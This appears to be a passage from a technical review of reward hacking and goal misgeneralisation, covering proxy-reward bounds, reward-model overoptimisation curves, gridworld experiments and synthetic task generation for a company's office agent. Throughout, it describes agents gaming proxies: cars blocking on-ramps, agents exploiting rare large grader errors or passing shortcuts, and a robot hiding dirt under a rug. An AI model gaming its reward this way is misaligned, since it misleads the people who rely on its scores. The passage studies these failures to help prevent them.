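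$M\hat{R}$ is the part of the proxy reward that a change of policy can affect. Its length is the proxy reward gained per unit of policy change when training moves straight along $M\hat{R}$, and a step at an angle $\varphi$ to that direction gains $\cos\varphi$ times as much. The true reward could be at an angle of up to $\theta$ from the proxy, so if $\varphi + \theta$ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$, the step would reduce some true reward within that limit.

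In the table, the angle between the rewards is 60 degrees, so the rule's threshold is the sine of that angle, 0.87. When the idle time runs out, the gain per unit of change drops to half its initial value, which is below the threshold, so the rule stops training at a true return of 0.6. Developers who believed the angle was at most 20 degrees would use a threshold of 0.34, continue training, and end at a true return of 0.5. Even the correct stopping point gives a true return far below the 1 that comes from working all the time.

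With a correct limit on the angle, early stopping prevented every fall in the experiments, but it gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule stops when any reward within the limit might fall, even though most would still be rising.

### The correlated-proxy bound

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) replaces the angle with a correlation that developers can estimate from examples. It starts from a reference policy $\pi_0$, such as the company's agent before this round of training. A proxy is $r$-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ over the states and actions that $\pi_0$ produces. The proxy is hackable if maximising it can give a lower true return than $\pi_0$ gets. This definition counts fewer proxies as hackable than the one Skalse and colleagues use, because ranking two policies wrongly isn't enough.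 *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition to prove a guarantee for corrected proxies.

One of their cases is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true reward is short journey times and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speed means shorter journeys, but cars trained on the proxy learned to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway sped up while the cars stuck on the ramps waited indefinitely.

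The bound takes only a few lines. Standardise both rewards by subtracting their averages under $\pi_0$ and dividing by their standard deviations, and call the results $Z$ (true) and $\hat{Z}$ (proxy). Then

$$\hat{Z} = rZ + E$$

where, under $\pi_0$, the remainder $E$ has mean zero, variance $1 - r^2$ and no correlation with $Z$. Now average both sides over the behaviour of a new policy $\pi$. The proxy gain equals $r$ times the true gain plus the new average of $E$. That average can't move far unless behaviour changes a lot, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits it to $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, where

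$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{(\mu_\pi(s,a) - \mu_{\pi_0}(s,a))^2}{\mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)}$$

is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures (here scaled to sum to 1). Rearranging gives, in standard deviations,

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

With $r = 0.8$, the square root of $1 - r^2$ is 0.6. A proxy gain of 0.9 at a divergence of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375. If training continues until the proxy gain is 1.2 and the divergence is 4, the guaranteed gain falls to (1.2 − 1.2)/0.8 = 0. The proxy gain has increased, but the bound now guarantees only that the agent is no worse than it was at the start.

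A weaker proxy lowers the best guarantee the bound can give, even though the bound divides by $r$, because the proxy gain can't exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. At a divergence of 1, the guarantee is at most 0.5 when $r = 0.8$ and about 0.15 when $r = 0.3$.

For a pass/fail grader, the bound guarantees improvement only at small divergences. If each whole attempt counts as one action and the grader passes half of the reference agent's attempts, the standard deviation is 0.5, so even a perfect pass rate is a gain of only one standard deviation. With $r = 0.8$, the bound then guarantees no improvement once the divergence exceeds about 2.8. Divergence also compounds over long attempts. If an attempt has 20 independent steps that each contribute a divergence of 0.1, the total is $1.1^{20} - 1$, or about 5.7.

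The true gain can be positive even when the guaranteed gain is zero, because the bound subtracts the largest shift in $E$ that the divergence allows, and the actual shift may be small or even favourable. In the example with a proxy gain of 1.2, the true gain would be 1.5 if the average of $E$ had not moved. Any true gain from 0 to about 1.9 is compatible with the same correlation, proxy gain and divergence.

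Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases, for every $r$ between 0 and 1, where some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero. Their construction for $r = 0.5$ translates easily to the company. Suppose three outcomes are equally common under the reference agent:

| Outcome | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct refund | 1 | 1 |
| Botched refund | −1 | 0 |
| Complaint that the agent cannot influence | 0 | −1 |

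Training then makes every refund correct. The true gain is 0.82 standard deviations and the proxy gain is 0.41, but with a divergence of 2/3 the bound is −0.60. $E$ is the same for both kinds of refund and differs only for complaints. The agent can't change how often people complain, so the average of $E$ stays the same. The correlation $r$ still includes the grader's errors about complaints, which lowers the bound.

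### Penalising changes in behaviour

The bound suggests training on the proxy return minus a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Developers of language models already use a similar penalty, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, applied to the model's choices in each situation. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities of those choices.

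Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on choices alone can guarantee an improvement in general, since a small change in each choice can lead to very different situations. In their insulin-dosing simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks close to the reference policy, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the occupancy measure reflects the change in glucose directly. For a model that only writes text, the two kinds of KL penalty are the same, because each piece of text can arise from only one sequence of words. They can differ for the company's agent, because its tool calls change the databases and customers reply unpredictably.

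In the insulin simulator, the reference policy had a true return of −72.6 (in thousands), and unpenalised training on the proxy lowered it to −599. The KL penalty on choices gave −73.4, no better than the reference, while the chi-squared penalty on occupancy gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. The differences were smaller in a text-generation test that used a larger reward model as the true reward. The reference model scored 16.37, KL training 16.81 and chi-squared training 16.94. The researchers tried several penalty strengths and reported results for the one that scored best on the true reward, so a company without the true reward should expect smaller gains.

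### Rare behaviour with large errors

A KL penalty can fail even when the new policy hardly differs from the old one. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as true utility plus an error and examines how often the error is very large. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose the grader overrates the reference agent's behaviour by $t$ points with probability $1/t^2$, so that a 1,000-point error occurs about once in a million attempts. If the agent learns to trigger that error once in 100 attempts, its average proxy reward rises by 10 and the KL divergence is about 0.08. Triggering a 100,000-point error once in 10,000 attempts gives the same gain at a KL divergence of only about 0.0013. By choosing rarer and larger errors, the agent can keep the gain while the KL penalty shrinks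 towards zero. Its true utility hardly changes because it behaves as before in nearly all attempts.

The chi-squared divergence is about 100 in both cases, so it does reflect the change. More generally, a proxy gain can't exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ standard deviations of the proxy reward under the reference policy, which is a useful limit as long as that standard deviation is finite.

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty makes true utility grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of utility in practice. They also tested two open reward models, which are programs trained to score text as people would. Most of the score distributions appeared close to normal, although one test on random text was ambiguous. A search for high-scoring text found nothing worth exploiting, since using the best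 example 1% of the time would have required more than 13 units of KL divergence and raised the reward by less than 0.03. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. A pass/fail grader can't produce unlimited scores, so the company avoids the failure that heavy-tailed errors can cause, but it could still see the ordinary decline that Karwowski and colleagues describe.

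### Low average error and policy-aware learning

For a pass/fail grader, the more relevant worry is that developers judge it by its average accuracy. Suppose the reference agent takes a shortcut in 1% of attempts, and the grader always passes it even though a customer would always reject it. If the grader is right about everything else, it is 99% accurate on that agent's attempts. An agent trained to maximise the grader's score could take the shortcut every time, which would give it a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 0.

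If we apply the coverage bound to behaviour instead of tasks, with $C = 100$, an average error of 0.01 can grow to 1. The company would need 99.9% accuracy to rule out an error above 0.1 after such a change in behaviour.

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, make the same argument about learned simulators, where an agent can exploit a simulator that is accurate on average but wrong about one crucial event. They propose to train the simulator against the policies that would exploit it:

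$$\min_{\widehat{M}} \; \max_{\pi} \; \left| V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\widehat{M}) \right|$$

$V_\pi(M)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in the real environment and $V_\pi(\widehat{M})$ is its return in the simulator. One player searches for the policy with the largest gap between these returns, and the other adjusts the simulator to reduce that gap.

To make the search practical, the method trains an agent in the real environment with the simulator's prediction error as its reward. The agent therefore seeks out situations where the simulator is wrong, and what it finds there becomes new training data. Dann and colleagues prove that the largest possible gap is at most a constant times the best return such an agent can earn. In continuous-control experiments, the method reduced prediction error in the situations that mattered for decisions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

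They extend the framework to learned rewards and treat reward hacking as another form of the same problem. For the company, this would mean training an agent to find attempts that the grader scores wrongly, then correcting the grader on those attempts. But to know that a score is wrong, someone has to know the right one. The method therefore can't replace human grading, but it can make human grading far more useful by directing it to the attempts where the grader is most exploitable.

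### What the company can compute

Without any true rewards, the company can measure the proxy gain, the spread of proxy scores and whether they have a heavy tail. It can also estimate how far the agent's behaviour has moved. Laidlaw and colleagues do this by training a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, although such an estimate carries no guarantee of its own. The company can't compute the correlation $r$, the angle limit $\theta$ or the size of the grader's errors, because each compares the proxy with the true reward.

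A little human grading would help, if people can agree on what counts as success. Suppose staff score 50 of the reference agent's attempts and find a correlation of 0.8 with the grader. A rough 95% interval for $r$ runs from 0.67 to 0.88, so the guarantee of 0.375 could be anywhere from about 0.24 to 0.49. The estimate of $r$ stays valid as the agent trains, because $r$ refers only to the reference agent. But each round of training can increase the divergence and weaken the guarantee.

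The sample also reveals little about behaviour that the reference agent rarely shows. If the agent takes a shortcut once in 1,000 attempts, there is a 95% chance that none of the 50 sampled attempts will include it. If training later made the shortcut common, the company could see the divergence jump and the pass rate rise. Both measures would change in the same way if the agent had learned to do something good that the reference agent rarely did, so somebody would have to grade the new attempts to tell which had happened.

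## Experiments in small environments where the true objective is known

Researchers who build a small environment can write the true reward as a program that scores any attempt at any task, so they don't need people to grade each new behaviour. They hide the program, or some of the tasks, from training and then use the program to score the trained agent. This lets them measure $J_{\text{train}}$, $J_{\text{mid}}$ and $J_{\text{target}}$ at any stage of training, which benchmarks seldom allow.

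Researchers can also study one error at a time. In experiments on goal misgeneralisation, the agent trains with the true reward on unrepresentative tasks, so the whole gap between proxy and true performance comes from task mismatch. In experiments on overoptimisation, where proxy reward keeps rising while true reward falls, the kind of task stays the same, so the gap comes from reward error. If researchers change only one thing, such as the position of a coin, and the agent's behaviour changes, they know the cause.

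Researchers usually design these environments so that a proxy can go wrong. The experiments can show that a particular mismatch between the proxy and the true objective is enough to cause a failure, and how large the failure is, but not how often large systems run into that mismatch.

### The wrong goal in CoinRun and the mazes

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of the problem. The researchers modified CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places during testing, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. They still avoided the obstacles, so they had kept their skills,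 but they behaved as if their goal were to move right.

The agents had trained on 100,000 different levels, but the coin was at the end of every one. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, goal misgeneralisation became much less common, and larger shares reduced it further. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end missed it somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

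The coverage bound gives no reason to expect that 2% would help so much. If the coin is in a random place in 2% of training levels and in all test levels, $C$ is 50. An agent that ignored the coin would fail at most 2% of training levels, and $50 \times 0.02 = 1$, so under the bound it could still fail every test level. Developers who saw a 98% success rate in training would have little reason to suspect that the agent was ignoring the coin.

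In a maze game, agents that had always found cheese in the top right corner still went to that corner when the researchers moved the cheese. Varying the cheese's position within a region around the corner helped, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

In another version, agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and were then offered a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. That choice is a mistake only if the developers cared about shape rather than colour, and the training reward was the same either way. The company's unspecified objective leaves a similar question open.

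A proxy goal can also be a useful step towards the real one. In the keys-and-chests game, the agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Agents trained with twice as many chests as keys learned to value keys highly. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, these agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Similarly, an office agent trained on requests that always lack some detail might keep looking things up after it has everything it needs.

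Each agent in these experiments has two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts future reward. In CoinRun, the critic gave high values to the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the actor ran through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, although the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall. The two networks had learned different wrong goals from the same reward, so someone who inspected only the critic would have predicted the agent's behaviour incorrectly.

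### Training on rare levels with high regret

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tests whether developers can prevent agents from learning a proxy goal by choosing training levels with high regret, where the agent's return falls far short of the best achievable. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and the proxy goal and true goal call for different behaviour in a share $q$ of training levels. An agent that always pursues the proxy goal loses at most $q$ on average. Training that gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return can therefore produce such an agent whenever $q \le \varepsilon$.

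If training instead brings the agent's largest regret to within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, the agent's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in every level, however rare. This guarantee holds when the agent can see the whole level, since some policy then has zero regret everywhere. It also assumes ideal training, so the researchers tried real algorithms in three gridworlds (simple mazes on a grid).

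| Environment | Proxy goal | Common levels | Rare levels | Share of rare levels that random sampling needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese elsewhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

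They varied the share of rare levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 and tested the agents only on rare levels. The last column gives results for domain randomisation, the standard method, which samples levels at random from a fixed mix. Below the share shown, its agents did well on common levels but competently pursued the proxy goal on rare ones. The 2% that helped in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

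The regret-based methods were robust prioritised level replay, which stores levels with high regret and trains on them repeatedly, and ACCEL, which also makes small random edits to stored levels. Both require the best possible return for each level. The practical estimate is the highest return achieved on that level so far. The researchers also tried an "oracle" that calculates the exact value with a graph algorithm.

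In the corner environment, when rare levels made up 1% of the underlying mix, every regret-based version succeeded and random sampling failed. ACCEL with the oracle succeeded in all three environments at every share above zero, down to 1 in 100,000. When the mix contained no rare levels, the main versions had none to amplify, because the researchers had chosen edits that couldn't turn a common level into a rare one. If they allowed such edits, ACCEL could succeed even without rare levels in the mix.

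With the practical estimate, however, ACCEL did worse than random sampling on keys and chests. Suppose the agent has never opened more than one of the three chests in some level. The estimate treats one chest as the best possible result, so the estimated regret is close to zero even though the agent is two chests short, and ACCEL has no basis for keeping the level. The rare levels have few chests, so an agent is unlikely to open them all by chance and correct the estimate.

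The company has no oracle for the best possible handling of a request. These experiments also score rare levels with the true reward, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong there. The company's grader would have to score the requests on which it is probably least reliable.

### True score against distance from the starting model

Researchers can use the same design with language models, though these aren't small environments, by treating another model's scores as the true objective. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard. They used it to label the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of the labels. They then optimised a language model's responses against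 a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

They optimised in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. In both cases they measured distance from the starting model as $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score, set to zero at the start, followed

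$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. Differentiating shows where the gold score peaks. For best-of-$n$ this is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain is gone at $e$ (about 2.7) times that distance.

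Best-of-$n$ rarely gets far past its peak because its KL divergence, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, grows only logarithmically with the number of samples. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 samples. With 60,000 samples it is still 1.16, and losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning can move away from the initial model much faster, since each update starts from the model that the last one produced. Without a penalty, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

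Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it successfully predicted results at $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting model, because its slope is infinite there.

Larger proxy reward models lowered $\beta$, so the gold score peaked higher. More data generally helped too, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Enlarging the language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters reduced the gain from optimisation and hardly changed the distance at which the gold score peaked. This is mildly reassuring, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

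A KL penalty during reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. The penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

Random noise in the proxy can't explain the eventual fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. A response with a proxy score two points above average then has an expected true score one point above average. The expected true gain is only half the proxy gain, but it never turns negative. Gao and colleagues think the fall mostly comes from responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and continue to reward length after extra length stops helping.

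The setup leaves out the difference between the gold model and what people want. The gold and proxy models also share an architecture, so their errors may be more alike than those of a grader and a customer. The models being trained were too weak to manipulate their reward model deliberately, and such manipulation could produce failures that these curves don't predict.

### Later tests of the curves

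Several later papers found the same rise and fall with other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments of which response was better in place of a gold score. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, but a quadratic in $d$, which is the form of the best-of-$n$ formula, had about the same error, so these data support the shape of the curve more than either exact formula.

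*RePO* (2025) fitted the formula to another preference method after replacing $d$ with the average margin between preferred and rejected responses. This fit adds only modest support for the formula, because a curve with two adjustable constants can fit many patterns that rise once and then fall. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), concludes that overoptimisation persists across reinforcement learning, direct preference methods and best-of-$n$ selection.

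Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, the true scores of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A dataset of $M$ comparisons mentions at most $2M$ responses, of which a fraction $p$ suit any given prompt. The best a developer can do with such data is to pick the best of about $2pM$ draws, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number. Adding a limit $K$ on the KL divergence gives

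$$\text{true gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

With $p = 0.01$ and 100,000 comparisons, the data limit the gain to about $3.9\sigma$, and a KL divergence beyond 7.6 can't raise that limit. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the limit only to about $4.1\sigma$.

A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 comparisons, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them. The peak gold score rose roughly linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This fit explained 97% to 99% of the variation with noise-free labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. If the trend continues, another 500-fold increase in data would raise the peak score only about three quarters as much as the increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons did. For the smallest proxies, though, the fit was not significantly better than one with plain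 $\log M$, under which both increases would raise the score by the same amount.

Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The improvement could therefore come from more kinds of prompt as well as more comparisons. Aouad and colleagues used only best-of-$n$ selection and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates reinforcement learning, so they haven't shown that the rule holds when a model's weights change. They located each peak with the gold model, so the company would need true scores to know when it had reached its own peak.

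### A cleaning robot with a rug

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) presents a much simpler case of reward error. A robot on a 5-by-5 grid has 40 steps to clean up four patches of dirt. The proxy reward uses a cheap sensor to count the cells that don't look dirty, while the true reward counts only dirt that the robot delivers to a bin. The robot therefore earns the same proxy reward for covering a patch with a rug as for removing it.

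One agent trained on the sensor's signal, and a second trained on the same signal minus a penalty for covering dirt or still carrying it at the end.

| | Sensor only | Sensor with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Final proxy reward | 23 | 23 |
| True reward (maximum 4) | 0 | 2 |
| Patches covered | 2 | 0 |

The proxy score alone didn't distinguish the two agents. The study reports only one training run of each agent on a single layout, and the second agent also had 300 more training episodes and a set of demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of every training batch. The results therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from the penalty. The numbers are also inconsistent. The first agent's sensor reading rises from 20 to 23, a gain of 3, but Osei reports a gain of 2.

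The more general difficulty is that Osei knew how the robot could cheat. In this environment, an episode's proxy gain always equals its true reward plus the number of penalised events. Subtracting one point per event would give the true reward exactly, and Osei subtracted two. The second agent never received the true reward itself, but it could be calculated from the proxy gain and the penalty. The company could design such a penalty only for shortcuts it had already identified.

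### Proxies tuned on the real task

Some methods use the true objective to design the proxy. Ferreira, Nierhoff and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Synthetic Environments and Reward Networks for Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to act as whole environments, producing both the next state and the reward. New agents trained only in these synthetic environments could then solve the real task. On CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, they needed about 6,800 training steps on average, compared with 16,900 for agents trained in the real environment.

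This may sound like evidence that an agent can learn from a proxy while the real objective stays hidden. But the procedure for building the proxy was

$$\psi^* = \arg\max_\psi F(\theta^*(\psi); \mathcal{E}_{\text{real}}), \qquad \theta^*(\psi) = \arg\max_\theta F(\theta; \mathcal{E}_{\text{syn},\psi})$$

where $F$ is the total reward, $\theta$ the agent's weights and $\psi$ the weights of the synthetic environment. An inner loop trains agents on several slightly different synthetic environments. An outer loop then tests those agents on the real task and shifts $\psi$ towards the versions that produced the best ones. Only the inner loop is blind to the real objective.

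The outer loop used 16 versions per round and tested each resulting agent for 10 real episodes. Fifty rounds were often enough, or 8,000 real episodes in total. Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that building a synthetic environment takes more real interaction than training one agent directly, so it reduces real interaction only when developers want to train many agents. For the company, each real episode would be a real request with a correct grade, and the company was struggling to obtain 50 of these.

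The proxy's success is also less surprising because it was tuned on the real task. The synthetic environments produced different distributions of states from the real ones and gave denser rewards, which the researchers think steer agents towards useful situations. A proxy doesn't need to resemble the real task if it was selected for its effect on agents using thousands of real test scores. Synthetic environments tuned with one set of agent settings worked poorly when those settings changed. The method also failed on harder simulated-robot tasks with the computing power available.

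Reward networks, the paper's other method, keep the real environment's dynamics and learn only a reward. Two of the four versions add the learned reward to the real one, and two replace it. One of the replacement versions failed more often, perhaps because it is harder to learn a useful reward without the real one. When the researchers trained a different kind of agent from the one used to tune the reward networks, some versions first taught it good behaviour and then made that behaviour worse. The researchers couldn't explain the decline. Stopping training early avoided it, but this again required someone to watch performance on the real task.

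Ferreira's later thesis, *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* (2025), also explores a general simulator, pretrained on randomly generated data, in which agents can train without interacting with the real environment. This setup is closer to the company's position because it has no outer loop that uses real test scores to shape the simulator for each task.

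## How training tasks are generated from an environment

A company with no real tasks has to build its training tasks from its tools and what its developers already believe about their customers.

### Writing first or exploring first

The quickest method is to give a language model the tool documentation and have it write tasks. The tasks will sound like real requests, because the model has read many of them, but nobody has checked that they can be completed in the sandbox. For example, no agent can complete "Move Dana Reed's appointment to Friday and refund the difference" if the payments tool only issues full refunds. Mai and colleagues consider this the main weakness of task-first methods, whose instructions often look plausible but fail when executed.

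With an accurate grader, an impossible task only wastes computing time, but with a lenient one it is harmful, because any attempt that passes only appears to have succeeded.

The other approach is to let an agent explore the sandbox without a task, then have a language model describe part of what it did as if someone had asked for it. This largely ensures that the task can be executed, because the agent has already done it once. But exploration alone doesn't steer the agent towards what customers care about, so common requests may not be common among the generated tasks. For example, the agent might open an empty folder and then list the calendar's colour settings, which makes an executable task that nobody would request. AgentEvolver and CuES both explore first, and both add guidance to limit drift towards such tasks.

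### AgentEvolver's generator

Zhai and colleagues wrote environment profiles that list the kinds of entities in an environment, their attributes and the operations they support. In the company's profile, an appointment would be an entity, its time and customer would be attributes, and cancelling it would be an operation. The profile steers exploration towards the parts of the environment that people are likely to use.

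A language model, Qwen-Plus, then explores at a high temperature, which makes it choose less obvious actions more often. It spends its first three steps looking broadly at what is available, then follows up promising findings in depth. In this second phase it considers only its most recent observations, which is meant to stop it from settling into one pattern. The paper gives a value of 17 for AppWorld and 27 for BFCL, but describes it in one place as the number of observations the model considers and in another as a number of exploration steps.

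A language model then writes a task based on a condensed record of the exploration and a statement of user preferences about difficulty and style. In the experiments, each task was supposed to be hard and involve two entities, three attributes and three operations. Another model call extracts the recorded steps that complete the task, which serve as a reference solution. Because this solution comes from the exploration, the generator can set a task that the agent can't yet do and still have an answer to compare attempts with.

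Filters then remove duplicates, first by shared words and then by similarity of meaning. Finally, the system executes each reference solution in the environment and discards the task if the solution fails. This catches cases where the model that wrote the solution invented a step.

If developers have some real tasks, they can mix them in:

$$p_{\text{hybrid}}(g) = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{target}}(g) + \lambda\,p_{\text{task}}(g)$$

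Here $p_{\text{task}}$ is the distribution of generated tasks and $\lambda$ is their share of the mix. Since $p_{\text{hybrid}}$ is never below $(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{target}}$, the coverage ratio $C$ is at most $1/(1-\lambda)$. An even mix gives $C \le 2$, however bad the generated tasks are. This bound holds only if the developers can keep drawing new tasks from the target. With a fixed set of 90 real tasks, only the generator can cover the rest of the target.

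### The five stages of CuES

CuES begins by building a concept pool, a list of entities and actions taken from a description of the environment. Developers can add example tasks or a statement of what they need, but by default they supply neither. A model then turns the description and the pool into short principles about which kinds of action to prioritise.

In the second stage, an explorer sees only the actions it can currently execute, along with the principles and a few concepts drawn at random from the pool. A memory records the actions taken in similar states during earlier explorations, and the explorer favors untried ones. Mai and colleagues ran 500 explorations of up to 30 steps each.

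Task abstraction then looks for runs of consecutive steps that accomplish something a person might ask for. A batch of 30 steps contains 435 runs of at least two steps, so one exploration can produce several tasks of different lengths. For each candidate, a model writes the goal, the list of actions that achieves it and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The model is given a list of earlier goals to help it avoid repeats, and candidates that score below 0.7 are discarded.

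In the fourth stage, one model carries out the task again with the list of actions as a guide, and another judges whether the first model reached the goal by roughly the intended path. The last stage rewrites each goal that passes several times, adding hints from the action list in each round. With two rounds, every task enters training in three versions, from hardest to easiest.

### From raw actions to an accepted task

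Suppose an explorer in the company's sandbox takes six actions.

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List Monday's appointments | Three appointments |
| 2 | Open the 10 a.m. appointment | Dana Reed, deposit of 40 dollars |
| 3 | Cancel the appointment | Success |
| 4 | List Dana Reed's payments | One payment of 40 dollars |
| 5 | Refund the payment | Success |
| 6 | Open the file "policy" | "Deposits are not refundable" |

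A model might write "Refund Dana Reed's deposit for the appointment she cancelled" from steps 4 and 5. When the company resets its databases for the replay, the appointment returns to the calendar. The request is now wrong to say that she cancelled, because the explorer made that cancellation in step 3 and the reset undid it. The refund still goes through without an error message, so only a judge that compares the request with the calendar would reject the task.

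Steps 2 to 5 give a better candidate task, "Cancel Dana Reed's Monday appointment and refund her deposit". Replaying the steps from a fresh database works, the judge approves, and the task enters the training set with "open the appointment, cancel it, find the payment, refund it" as its reference solution. A first rewrite of the task could mention that the payments system holds the deposit, and a second could list the steps in order.

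But an agent trained on the accepted task learns to break the company's refund policy. The explorer read the policy one step after the run of steps used to create the task. Re-execution didn't catch the error because it only tests whether an agent can carry out the steps, not whether it should. To catch it, the company would have to include its refund policy in the written preferences or principles, so it would need to know beforehand that the policy matters.

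### Measuring the generated tasks

Mai and colleagues measure executability by the pass rate, the share of candidate tasks that survive re-execution. Candidates that fail never reach training, so the pass rate measures the pipeline's yield. At a pass rate of 0.167, the pipeline discards five out of six candidates, but every task used in training has passed re-execution.

Self-redundancy measures how diverse the generated tasks are. Each task is represented as a vector based on which words it contains, and the score is the average similarity between a task and its nearest neighbours among the generated tasks. Lower values mean less repetition.

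Relevance is a distance between the generated tasks and the benchmark's original ones. With $x$ and $x'$ drawn from the original tasks and $y$ and $y'$ from the generated ones, it is

$$\text{ED}_{\text{rel}} = \frac{2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert x-y\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert x-x'\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert y-y'\rVert}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-x'\rVert}$$

This is zero when the two sets have the same distribution. The company couldn't compute it, because it has no original tasks.

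The three measures can conflict. On WebShop, turning on the concept pool had these effects:

| | Without concept pool | With concept pool |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.167 | 0.211 |
| Self-redundancy | 0.678 | 0.557 |
| Relative distance from original tasks | 0.121 | 0.343 |

With the concept pool, the generated tasks were more executable, more varied and much further from the originals. On AppWorld, the pool also raised the pass rate from 0.616 to 0.664, but the distance from the original tasks hardly changed (0.044 to 0.051). The paper gives the batch size for the concept-pool runs as both 20 and 30, so the runs with and without the pool may also have differed in batch size.

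Mai and colleagues interpret the WebShop shift as useful broadening, because the original instructions were narrow. The distance can't confirm this, because it increases both when a generator adds useless tasks and when it leaves out necessary ones. Suppose half of a generator's tasks match the real ones and the other half are of a type nobody requests. Its coverage ratio $C$ is 2, which is quite good. Suppose a second generator's tasks all match real ones, but it never produces a type that makes up 5% of real requests. No finite $C$ exists for it. The distance grows with the square of the misplaced share, so if the extra type and the missing type are equally far from the other tasks, the first generator's distance is 100 times the second's, although the second generator's flaw is more serious.

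The best settings also differ between environments. Raising the confidence threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 increased the pass rate on AppWorld from 0.616 to 0.673 but lowered it on WebShop from 0.167 to 0.104. The model's confidence apparently didn't predict which tasks were possible in WebShop. Developers can tune the pass rate without any real tasks, so the company could find out whether its environment is more like AppWorld or WebShop.

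### How thoroughly language models explore

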